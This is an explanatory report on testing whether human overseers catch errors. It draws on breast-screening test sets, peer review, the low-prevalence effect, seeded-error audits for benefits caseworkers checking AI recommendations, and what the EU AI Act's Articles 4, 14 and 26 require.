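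Of the 18 breasts with cancer in the set, a reader could miss 14 without being an outlier. The rule identifies readers who do much worse than their colleagues, but it doesn't test whether a reader is safe. The more the group's scores vary, the worse a reader must do to stand out. US laboratories, by contrast, have to reach a fixed score. A benefits office that copied the outlier rule would also need a minimum detection rate, because if all its caseworkers were equally careless, none would be an outlier.

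When a British reader's score is an outlier, the organisers tell the reader and the regional quality assurance office, and offer support and training. Readers don't lose their jobs over one score. Michalopoulou and colleagues regard a very low score as a reason to investigate, since it may have an innocent explanation. The NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2024) also calls for an annual comparison of test results with real-life data. The data for a reader's appraisal include recall rate, cancer detection rate and the rate of cancers that the reader missed and a second reader found.

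Whether a scheme is compulsory matters too. Michalopoulou and colleagues invited 267 readers, but only 110 completed the test, and in France 16 of 133 did. Most of those who declined cited lack of time or clinical duties, but nobody knows how they would have scored.

The organisers can also design a set to address a particular weakness. In October 2021 they offered an optional set on features that do not need recall, because false alarms were increasing. *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, a collection of conference abstracts, reports that the recall rate was significantly lower afterwards among 317 readers who took part in the rounds before and after it. That could mean better judgement or just a higher threshold for flagging, and the recall rate alone doesn't show which.

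Australia's BreastScreen Reader Assessment Strategy (BREAST) dates from 2011 and works in a similar way. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes a set of 60 cases, 20 with a single biopsy-proven cancer and 40 that were still normal two years later. BREAST is more a training programme than an inspection. Readers earn professional development credits for it, according to *Radiologist Self-training*, and take the test at work or at a conference workshop. But *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases* notes that a lead radiologist can refer a reader to take it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Should breast radiologists undergo self-assessment test?* (2021) reports that Italy's radiological society introduced a national online self-test in 2018.

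### How test scores compare with clinical results

Several research groups have compared readers' test scores with their clinical records. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The table includes the comparison that Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) made in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* and three earlier ones that they summarise there.

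| Readers | Test | Correlation for finding cancer | Correlation for avoiding false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 US radiologists | 113 cases, 30 with cancer | No evidence of any | 0.41 |
| 39 UK readers | PERFORMS | 0.29 to 0.41 on several measures of both kinds | (same range) |
| 20 radiologists | 60 cases, 20 with cancer | 0.30 to 0.57 on several measures | None for test specificity |
| 41 Australian readers | BREAST, 60 cases | 0.44 | Not given |
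| 452 English readers | At least five PERFORMS sets | 0.18 | 0.15 (recall rate) |
| 83 US radiologists (Miglioretti and colleagues) | About 110 cases, all sets combined | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The English comparison is by far the largest and covers three years of screening, from 2013 to 2016. Its correlations are all statistically significant but weak. Test scores have a correlation of 0.18 with clinical detection rates, so they account for about 3 percent of the variation in those rates. The strongest correlation, 0.26, is between test scores and the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer.

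The clinical figures are partly to blame. A reader needed at least 4,500 first readings over the three years to be in the comparison. Someone with exactly that many would expect to find about 35 cancers, and chance alone would move that number up or down by about 6. In terms of the detection rate, that is a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000 women, while the standard deviation across all 452 readers was 1.55. Many readers had more cases than the minimum, so their figures were steadier, but a good part of the difference between readers was still luck. Noise of this kind weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

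observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of clinical figure)

If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.36 would show up as 0.18, so the test may be a better guide to skill than it appears from the table. However, a manager still has to act on the noisy score.

Outlier status did predict clinical performance somewhat. Of the 452 readers, the 56 who had been outliers at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. Over 1,500 first readings a year, the difference is about one cancer, which a second reader might still catch. The two groups' rates overlapped heavily. If the rates in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen outlier has a lower clinical detection rate than a randomly chosen colleague about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. This evidence seems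 strong enough to justify a conversation and some training, but far too weak to justify dismissing a reader.

Miglioretti and colleagues asked whether a different kind of test would do better. They built five sets, each with either 15 or 30 cancers, and made the cancers in some sets harder to see. With 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. With 15 cancers that were harder to see, the correlation for finding cancer rose to 0.46. It makes sense that obvious cancers would not separate good readers from poor ones. It is less clear why fewer cancers should help, as they acknowledge, though a test with fewer cancers is closer to ordinary work.

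The correlation of 0.46 is not a sound basis for a testing policy, because its confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.69 and it is the highest of several groupings. On one of the test sets with 30 cancers, the correlation was −0.51, so the radiologists who did better on the test tended to do worse in the clinic. That figure comes from only 15 radiologists and could easily be due to chance.

In *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024) looked instead at how 41 Australian readers' clinical results changed after their first BREAST test. Readers who caught more cancers in the test later improved more at work, with a correlation of 0.69. But those who raised more false alarms in the test also improved more, and the area under the ROC curve, which measures ability separately from readiness to flag, barely correlated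 with improvement (0.07). The readers who improved seem to have been the ones willing to recall patients. Some of the change was probably regression to the mean, because the 28 readers who improved had started with low detection rates and the 13 who declined had started with high ones.

### The laboratory effect

Comparing scores on different cases doesn't show whether people behave differently in a test. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory. The radiologists had already read some of these mammograms in the clinic, and the rest were new to them. On average, they did significantly better in the clinic. They also differed less from each other there, so the laboratory exaggerated the gap between the best and the worst.

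The radiologists did worse when they knew it was a test, whereas the blood lead laboratories did better. Unlike the laboratories, the radiologists had little at stake, since no patient was waiting for their answer. They also had less help than in the clinic, where Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that they could use computer-aided diagnosis, an early relative of today's AI tools.

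Soh and colleagues tried to remove such differences. Ten expert Australian readers each reread about 200 of their own past cases, some in their usual clinic and some in a laboratory built to resemble it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their new ratings scored 0.72 to 0.73 against the originals when they could see the woman's earlier mammograms, and 0.69 when they could not. Five other readers read one set twice under identical conditions, and their two sets of ratings scored only 0.77, so the test setting added little to readers' ordinary inconsistency.

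The readers tended to find more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, although the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of cases may explain part of this, because Soh and colleagues designed each set to include ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed. The clinical detection rate for each set was therefore around half, and a competent reader will usually do better than that on a second look.

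Test sets may be least reliable at measuring how readily people flag cases. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers who could recall as many cases as they liked recalled between 18.5 and 34 percent, compared with an Australian clinical standard of 10 percent for first screenings. They knew that no woman would come back for tests, and they may have expected an unusually high number of cancers. A caseworker in a test might also flag freely, because flagging makes no claimant wait and creates no backlog.

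### Peer review with RADPEER

Peer review needs no prepared cases. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who is reading a new scan looks at the patient's previous one, compares it with the colleague's report and gives the report a score. The 2016 version has three scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2 | The reviewer disagrees, but the miss is understandable |
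| 3 | The reviewer disagrees, and the colleague should have got it right |

Reviewers can add a letter to a score of 2 or 3, using "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter to the patient and "b" if it is likely to.

In peer review, radiologists judge real work that a colleague did without knowing that anyone would check that particular case, and the review takes little extra time. But reviewers record very few disagreements. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* contrasts the low rates in RADPEER and similar programmes with those in blinded studies, in which radiologists disagree on 30 percent of cases or more.

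One explanation is that radiologists are reluctant to criticise colleagues who may be reviewing them next month. The reviewer has also seen the first report, and a plausible report can steer a second reader much as an AI recommendation can. But some of the gap would exist even if reviewers caught and reported every error, because most disagreements concern something the first reader missed, and many ordinary scans have nothing to miss. If radiologists overlook 20 percent of abnormalities, they will miss something in 10 percent of scans in a study where half the scans are abnormal, but in only 1 percent of scans at a clinic where one in twenty is abnormal. Research studies also record a wider range of findings than a typical report does.

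Disagreement is easier to record when the reviewer is senior and has to sign the final report anyway. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* compared trainees' provisional reports on 1,250 CT scans with the consultants' final versions and found discrepancies in 14 percent. Consultants graded most of the discrepancies as minor, but 3 percent of all cases were graded 3b, the most serious grade. Trainees make more mistakes than their seniors, so these figures don't estimate what RADPEER misses.

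Reviewers can be too harsh as well. In *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, the reviewer who assigned the scores knew where each tumour had eventually appeared. This knowledge helps reviewers find out what went wrong, but a faint shadow looks much more obvious to someone who knows it became a cancer.

A benefits office could learn nothing from a peer-review scheme that reports no errors. Of the 970 recommendations the caseworker approved, 8 were wrong. If a colleague rechecks 50 of the approved claims at random and notices 60 percent of any errors among them, the review has about a 78 percent chance of finding none. That chance would be higher if the colleague were reluctant to report a friend. The office could improve the review by hiding the first decision and the caseworker's name from the reviewer. It could also plant known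 errors among the files to measure how many the reviewers catch and are willing to report.

Breast screening has a stronger form of peer review. In the NHS programme, two people routinely read every mammogram, and if only the second reader suspects cancer, a biopsy settles whether it is there. Neither reader has to accuse a colleague of a mistake. In many centres, however, the second reader can see the first reader's decision.

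### Multi-reader studies of AI

When a company wants to show that its AI helps radiologists, it commonly runs a multi-reader multi-case study. Several readers judge the same cases with and without the AI, usually with a gap of some weeks so that they forget the cases. Because every reader sees every case both ways, differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. The main result is typically an average:

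effect of the AI = average over readers of (AUC with AI − AUC without AI)

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. The analysis treats the readers as a sample of all the people who might use the device, and the cases as a sample of all the patients they might see. Differences between readers widen the margin of error around the average, but the study is not designed to measure them.

An average can hide the overseers an employer should worry about. Suppose eight of ten readers gain 0.05 with the AI and two lose 0.05. The average gain is 0.03, which supports buying the device even though two readers do their jobs worse with it. The average also doesn't show how the device would affect a reader who wasn't in the study.

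Such studies rarely include enough AI errors to judge one person. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study with unusually many, in which the AI missed the cancer in 14 of 60 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points when the AI missed the cancer. This is strong evidence of how such errors affect readers in general, but an individual who caught 7 of the 14 cancers the AI missed could have a true detection rate anywhere from 23 to 77 percent.

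### Adding AI to the test sets

The organisers of PERFORMS have begun to test AI, mostly by comparing it with human readers. Taib and colleagues tested a commercial system on the ten sets, where it had an AUC of 0.94, compared with an average of 0.88 for 1,258 human readers. Lunit, which makes the system, funded the work but had no part in producing it. *Evaluation of a digital breast tomosynthesis cancer detection AI* compared another system with 88 readers on 75 cases imaged with a newer, layered form of mammography. Neither comparison measures how well readers catch the AI's mistakes, because the readers never saw its output.

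The 2026 study with the 14 missed cancers, from the same university as PERFORMS, did test readers working with AI. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to be related work. It tracked the eye movements of ten NHS screening readers in 2024 and 2025 to see how wrong suggestions affected where they looked. Both studies were research projects, not tests that readers have to take every year.

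A regular test of this kind looks feasible because much of the material already exists. At the maker's recommended setting, Lunit's system missed 36 of the 318 breasts with cancer and wrongly flagged 111 of the 882 without. These are real errors with confirmed answers, so nobody would have to invent them. If each set included six of the missed cancers, a reader taking two sets a year would see 30 in two and a half years. A reader who caught every one would have enough cases to support a claim of catching "at least 90 percent" of such misses, which requires at least 29. By then, the hospital might well be using a newer version of the software that makes different mistakes.

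## Whether a good test score means errors are caught at work

Suppose a benefits office mixes 50 seeded errors into a caseworker's claims and the caseworker catches 45. The office would like to conclude that the caseworker also catches about nine in ten of the AI system's natural errors. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The caseworker catches most seeded errors.
2. Seeded errors are about as hard to catch as natural ones.
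3. The caseworker works the same way during the audit as at other times.

If all three are true, the caseworker catches most natural errors. But even the score is uncertain, since by chance 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 78 to 97 percent. A bigger worry is that the other premises could also be false, since radiologists' test scores correlate only weakly with their clinical results.

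### Errors that nobody noticed

An office builds its seeds from errors that somebody has recognised, so the seeds include too many errors that are easy to catch. Suppose half of an AI system's errors are misread payslips, which caseworkers catch 90 percent of the time, and half are undeclared second jobs, which they catch 15 percent of the time. They catch 52.5 percent of all errors. Out of 200 errors, the office's records would hold 90 misread payslips and 15 second jobs. If the office copies real errors in those proportions to make its seeds, caseworkers will catch 79 percent of them.

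The general formula is

expected score on seeds = m + v / m

where m is the average detection rate across natural errors and v is the variance of that rate from one kind of error to another. The score is accurate only if all errors are equally hard to catch. An error that nobody has ever caught adds no seeds at all, so it cannot lower the score. The estimate of remaining errors from seeds has the same weakness.

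The expert recheck of approved claims, described earlier, can correct most of this bias. It shows roughly how common each kind of error is, so the office can seed errors in those proportions. Errors that the experts also miss will still be absent from the seeded set.

A second difference is that an office usually seeds errors that change the outcome, because those are the ones that matter to claimants. AI systems can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, for example by ignoring a bank statement that happens to contain nothing important. This does no harm the first time, but the same fault will cause the system to miss a second job in another claim.

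People seem to find flaws especially hard to spot in arguments that reach the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long answers to questions in medicine, science, law and other fields, with experts' notes on their flaws. One set consists of arguments about whether a computer program is correct. Programmers identified the flaw in 60 percent of the flawed arguments, but in only 26 percent of those that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Part of this gap may come from the answer key, because the experts often disagreed about exactly what was wrong with these arguments.

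Some flaws in the collection were an AI's own mistakes, while experts wrote others or had an AI insert them. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the introduced flaws are partly artificial. The subjects differ too much for a comparison to show whether the introduced flaws were easier to find.

### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

A hospital experiment offers the most direct evidence on whether people work the same way in a test as on the job. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms under invented names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each mammogram was read by only one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

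| | Clinic (about 1% of cases had cancer) | Open test (50% had cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

A hospital that relied on the open test would have believed that its radiologists caught 88 percent of these cancers, but they caught 70 percent at work. The 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were visible, since in the test all six radiologists found the same seven and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

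Calculated from the averages, the radiologists' criterion was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the test, so they flagged more readily when they knew they were in a study. Their d′ was also higher in the test, at 1.8 compared with 1.4 in the clinic. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites evidence that d′ is a poor way to compare results when the share of targets changes, and that a related measure, d<sub>a</sub>, which allows the two bell curves to have different widths, works better. With the paper's recommended value for the ratio of the widths, d<sub>a</sub> is 1.2 in the clinic and 1.9 in the test, so the difference remains.

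The test differed from the clinic in two ways. The radiologists knew about the test, and cancers were far more common in it. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since doctors should try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting. The blood lead and mammography comparisons described earlier suggest opposite effects of knowing about a test, while the effect of rarity is much more consistent.

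### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for targets in a simulated baggage check and varied how often a target appeared. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to need more evidence before they report one.

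Some of these misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing the same button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that letting people correct their answers removes the effect in easy searches but not in hard ones. A benefits office could easily try an "Are you sure?" button, but it probably wouldn't be enough.

Wandering attention may matter more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. After one search in four, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People again missed more targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. If that is right, a short exam will overstate how many errors people catch in routine work, because it gives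 their minds less time to drift.

The effect also seems to apply separately to each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An AI system that gets 2 percent of claims wrong could make dozens of kinds of mistakes, each of which a caseworker sees once or twice a year.

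### How seeding changes the result

An audit adds errors to the queue, which makes them more common. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the error rate is 2 percent. Adding 50 seeded errors raises it to 70 of 1,050, or 6.7 percent.

The 2005 results allow a rough guess at the size of this effect. Between 1 and 10 percent prevalence, the miss rate fell by about 4 percentage points each time prevalence doubled. If caseworkers responded like those volunteers, they would miss about 26 percent of errors without the seeds and 18 or 19 percent with them. The audit would overstate their usual detection rate by about 7 points. Checking a claim is very different from searching a simulated bag, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

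Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the effect of seeding directly, though with students searching for rare Ts and Os. The researchers scattered 50 extra targets among 150 ordinary searches. When all the extra targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

In a later experiment, four fifths of the extra targets were one letter. Students' detection rate for that letter on the ordinary searches rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection improved even for students who got no feedback on the extra targets, which suggests seeing a target more often is enough. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the more common target. An office that mostly seeded misread payslips might therefore draw its caseworkers' attention to payslips without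 making second jobs any easier to catch.

It is less clear whether seeding makes people better at judging or only more willing to flag. Chen and Howe added enough extra targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and told the volunteers why. They compared this with a procedure in which two people searched each image. People who saw the extra targets found more of the real ones, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was about the same. False alarms did not increase in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, but they were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′, a measure of sensitivity.

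The office has a good answer to this objection if it keeps seeding errors permanently. The higher prevalence then becomes normal, and any natural errors that caseworkers catch because of it are a benefit. The objection is much stronger against an annual audit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and false alarms rose as well. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of such a burst wears off within a few dozen searches, which could be by the next morning for a caseworker who handles 40 claims a day.

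An office that wants to know how its caseworkers do without this help can use fewer seeded errors. Seeding ten errors per 1,000 claims raises the share of claims with errors only from 2 to 3 percent, but one caseworker then needs about six months to see 50 seeded errors.

### Learning what the test contains

Caseworkers who get feedback on planted errors will learn which kinds the office usually plants. Some laboratories use blind testing to keep people from making a special effort on tests, but it does not stop this, because people can learn the usual kinds of error without recognising any particular one as planted.

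Teaching to the test is harmless to the extent that the test covers the errors that occur in real cases. A caseworker who now checks the dates on every payslip, because the planted errors so often involve payslips, is doing the job properly. The office makes a mistake only when it treats the score as evidence about kinds of errors it never plants.

The office can test whether caseworkers also catch unfamiliar kinds of error by keeping some kinds out of caseworkers' training and seeding them for the first time late in the year. If caseworkers catch 90 percent of the familiar kinds and 50 percent of the new ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how they will handle a kind of mistake the AI system has not made before. The office can use each kind of error for this test only once, so it needs a supply of them.

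### When the answer key is wrong

Every score depends on somebody knowing the right answer, and even experts can get it wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research problems, with solutions, from specialists. They gave the problems to several AI systems and at first thought that the best one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had failed several of them. Then they went back to the specialists and learned that the solutions they had been given for those problems contained subtle errors. After the corrections, Astra was right in all of these cases and scored 49 out of 50.

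Other physics tests had far more serious problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 cases marked as AI errors on six widely used tests. The question or answer key was faulty in 194 cases, and the grading was faulty in 95. Only 19 were real mistakes by the AI. Some of the grading faults were trivial, as when a program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key contained the equivalent expression √6P/18.

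The physicists mainly examined cases that already looked like errors, so these figures do not mean that most answer keys are wrong. But as AI systems improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faults in the key account for a growing share of apparent mistakes.

Seeds are fairly safe from this problem because someone who doubles the earnings in a correct recommendation knows that the result is wrong. The risk is greater for ordinary recommendations that the office assumes are correct. The table shows how mistakes in the experts' answer key would affect the results for the caseworker who flagged 12 of 20 wrong recommendations and 18 of 980 correct ones.

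| What the experts got wrong | True detection rate | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 980 (1.8%) |
| 5 of the 18 "false alarms" were real errors | 17 of 25 (68%) | 13 of 975 (1.3%) |
| 10 of the approved recommendations were also wrong | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 970 (1.9%) |

An office can uncover the second situation by letting caseworkers challenge their false alarms. Nobody will challenge the third, since the caseworker and the experts agree. Rechecking only disagreements, as Chandra and colleagues did with Astra's apparent failures, can raise a score but never lower it. The office should therefore also have someone recheck a random sample of the cases where the caseworker's answer matches the key.

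### Errors the overseer cannot verify

Overseers cannot recognize some errors even when all the evidence is on the screen. This should be uncommon in benefits work, because most questions can be answered from documents. It is a more serious problem where people use AI for work they could not easily do themselves.

Physics is an extreme case. A typical problem in *TheoPhysEval* would take a leading expert up to a day, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Astra solved them at an average cost of under $3 each. Overseers who checked its work by redoing the calculations would lose most of the time it saves.

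The same may be becoming true in medicine. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues picked medical exam questions that language models found difficult and collected the models' wrong answers. One clinician identified the actual error in 34 percent of them, while the best AI model identified it in 80 percent. A panel of clinicians might have done better. If the clinician's figure is close to typical, though, neither more careful reading nor a refresher course on automation bias would close the gap. The people who questioned a chatbot about law and medicine in the earlier experiments had a similar problem.

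An examiner can test the oversight of an AI system more capable than they are, because they only need to know the answer, and they can know it without solving the problem. Many of the physicists adapted calculations from their own papers, so they started with most of the work done. The one problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the person who set it had the equation from the start.

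Planting an error gives an examiner the same advantage. Someone who alters one step of a long correct proof knows where the mistake is, even if they would never have found it themselves. So an office can use planted errors to test overseers on work too hard for the examiner to check from scratch, as long as it has good reason to believe the original was correct.

The examiner cannot plant a kind of mistake they have never thought of. The weaker systems in *TheoPhysEval* made some errors that would have been obvious to an expert, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem, but the errors of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came second, were subtle. Planted errors based on a weaker system's mistakes may therefore be too easy to catch.

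Overseers can still catch some errors made by an AI that knows much more than they do. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem that asked for the sum of three quantities. In all four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the quantities, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. Few people could have worked out the three numbers, but a careful reader could notice that the answer did not match the question. An organisation can reasonably test its overseers on this kind of checking, as long as it does not present the score as evidence that they could find a mistake in the calculation of the three numbers.

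### What AI-assisted checking changes

A second AI can help the overseer check the first. The extended 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws* cites a 2022 experiment in which people who saw an AI's criticisms of a summary found about 50 percent more flaws than they did unassisted. The best models now find far more medical errors than the clinician did, so an organisation that refused such help would probably let more errors through.

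A test of this arrangement measures the person and the checking tool together. Suppose the tool flags 80 of 100 planted errors, and the caseworker accepts every warning without opening a file. The 80 percent detection rate does protect claimants, but the caseworker has added nothing to it, and all 20 errors the tool missed get through. The office should therefore report the detection rate separately for errors the tool flagged and errors it did not. It also needs to include some false warnings in the test to see whether caseworkers dismiss them.

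The office should also ask for reasons. In one science set, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as two other models at telling flawed answers from sound ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. A warning with the wrong explanation could lead a caseworker to check the wrong document, find nothing wrong, and approve the claim.

Checking tools may also miss the same errors as the system they check, especially if both use the same underlying model. Planted errors written by people may not reveal this, because neither the tool nor the system produced them. Errors that the system made on its own are a better test.

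### Loss of skill and how often to retest

A good score also goes out of date, because overseers who work with a reliable AI system get less practice at the task, and they need their own task skills when the system is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined without the AI. If adenomas were equally common in both periods, the doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth.

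The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The centres were also much busier in the second period, and tired doctors find less. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and it would be surprising if people with that much experience lost a fifth of their ability in three months. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether overseers keep their skill rather than assume they do.

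It also allows a rough calculation of how often to check. If a caseworker loses a share f of their detection rate every three months, the time in months until it reaches the lowest acceptable level is

t = 3 × ln(lowest acceptable rate / current rate) / ln(1 − f)

The table applies this to a caseworker who now catches 90 percent of errors in an office that requires at least 80 percent. The first and last rows use the ends of the study's 95 percent confidence interval, which is a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

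| Share of the detection rate lost in three months | Time to fall from 90% to 80% |
|---|---|
| 6% | About 6 months |
| 21% (the study's main result) | About 6 weeks |
| 37% | About 3 weeks |

An annual test looks too infrequent under any of these assumptions, and a test every six months is barely frequent enough under the most favourable one. The calculation assumes that the decline continues at a steady rate, which nobody has shown. The decline could level off after the first few months, and caseworkers may not lose skill the way endoscopists do.

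There is also little point in testing more often than the office can gather enough seeds. A caseworker who sees four a week sees about 50 in three months. Comparing two such quarters would reveal a fall from 90 to 71 percent more often than not, but would usually miss a fall from 90 to 85. The office could detect smaller declines by pooling its caseworkers' results.

A sensible plan would be to review each caseworker's results every three months at first, then every six months if the results stay steady for a year. A major update to the AI system should trigger a new round straight away, with seeds based on the new version's errors.

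## What the EU AI Act asks of overseers, and whether documents can satisfy it

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum detection rate for overseers, and no article expressly requires anyone to measure their detection rate. Three provisions deal with the people who work with AI systems. Article 4 covers the AI literacy of staff in general, Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, and Article 26(2) covers the choice of people to oversee those systems.

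The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A benefits office that buys its system is a deployer, and one that builds its own is usually both.

Inspectors receive almost all proof of compliance as documents, including the results of a seeded-error audit. The important distinction is between documents that record an activity, such as a course or an appointment, and those that record how well people caught errors.

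### AI literacy under Article 4

Article 4 has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of AI systems, whether high-risk or not. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced the text of Article 4 on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together.

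| | Original text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations must take measures | "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level that staff must reach | "Sufficient" | No "specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |

The Act defines AI literacy as skills, knowledge and understanding. Under the original text, a regulator could have argued that caseworkers who cannot recognise the system's typical mistakes lack sufficient skill. Even that text was not strict, because the office could have replied that it had done its best.

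Under the new text, the office only has to show that it took suitable measures. A course outline and an attendance list are good evidence of that. Even if every caseworker failed a test on the course, the office would probably still have complied.

When choosing a course, organisations must still consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it affects. A general video about chatbots would be a poor fit for caseworkers who check benefit recommendations. But an inspector can judge whether a course suits the staff from its material too, without testing anyone.

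In the recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, the European Union says that strict literacy duties did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular. This argument is fair for a florist who uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but less persuasive for an agency that decides who gets benefits. However, such an agency must also comply with Article 26(2), which the amendment left unchanged.

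### What Article 14 asks of providers

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and instructs the deployer to carry out others.

The article then lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares what a provider might put on file with the evidence that would show the measure works.

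| Overseers must be able to | What a provider might file | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A manual that lists known errors | How many seeded errors trial users catch with the provider's screen |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | Whether trial users follow wrong advice less often when they see the warning |
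| Interpret the output correctly | A guide to what each score means | Trial users' explanations of sample outputs |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A picture of the override button | A trial in which an override really changes the payment |
| Stop the system safely | A written stop procedure | A drill |

Documents can come close to showing that the requirements in the last two rows are met, because an engineer can check once whether a button works. The first three rows depend on people, and caseworkers may be unable to spot a misread payslip even when the manual describes the error perfectly. Much of the evidence on training suggests that this is common.

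Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. An inspector can easily confirm that two people signed, but the signatures don't show that either would have noticed a false match.

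### What Article 26(2) asks of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An office would need different evidence for each of these four requirements.

Training is the easiest requirement to document. A written delegation of powers can show formal authority, but Poland's employment advisers had formal authority and were not always free to use it. Evidence of support could include the number of claims per caseworker and the documents that appear on the screen. Competence is the hardest to prove, because a training record does not establish it.

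Many organisations don't even have a training record. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether they are competent.

Deployers also have to monitor the system, follow the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs may show that a caseworker approved a recommendation four seconds after opening it, which is a reason to investigate, but they don't show whether the recommendation was right. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, lists four oversight tasks for deployers: following the instructions, carrying out the oversight measures, ensuring suitable input data and suspending use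 when risks arise. A deployer could do all four without learning how many errors its overseers catch.

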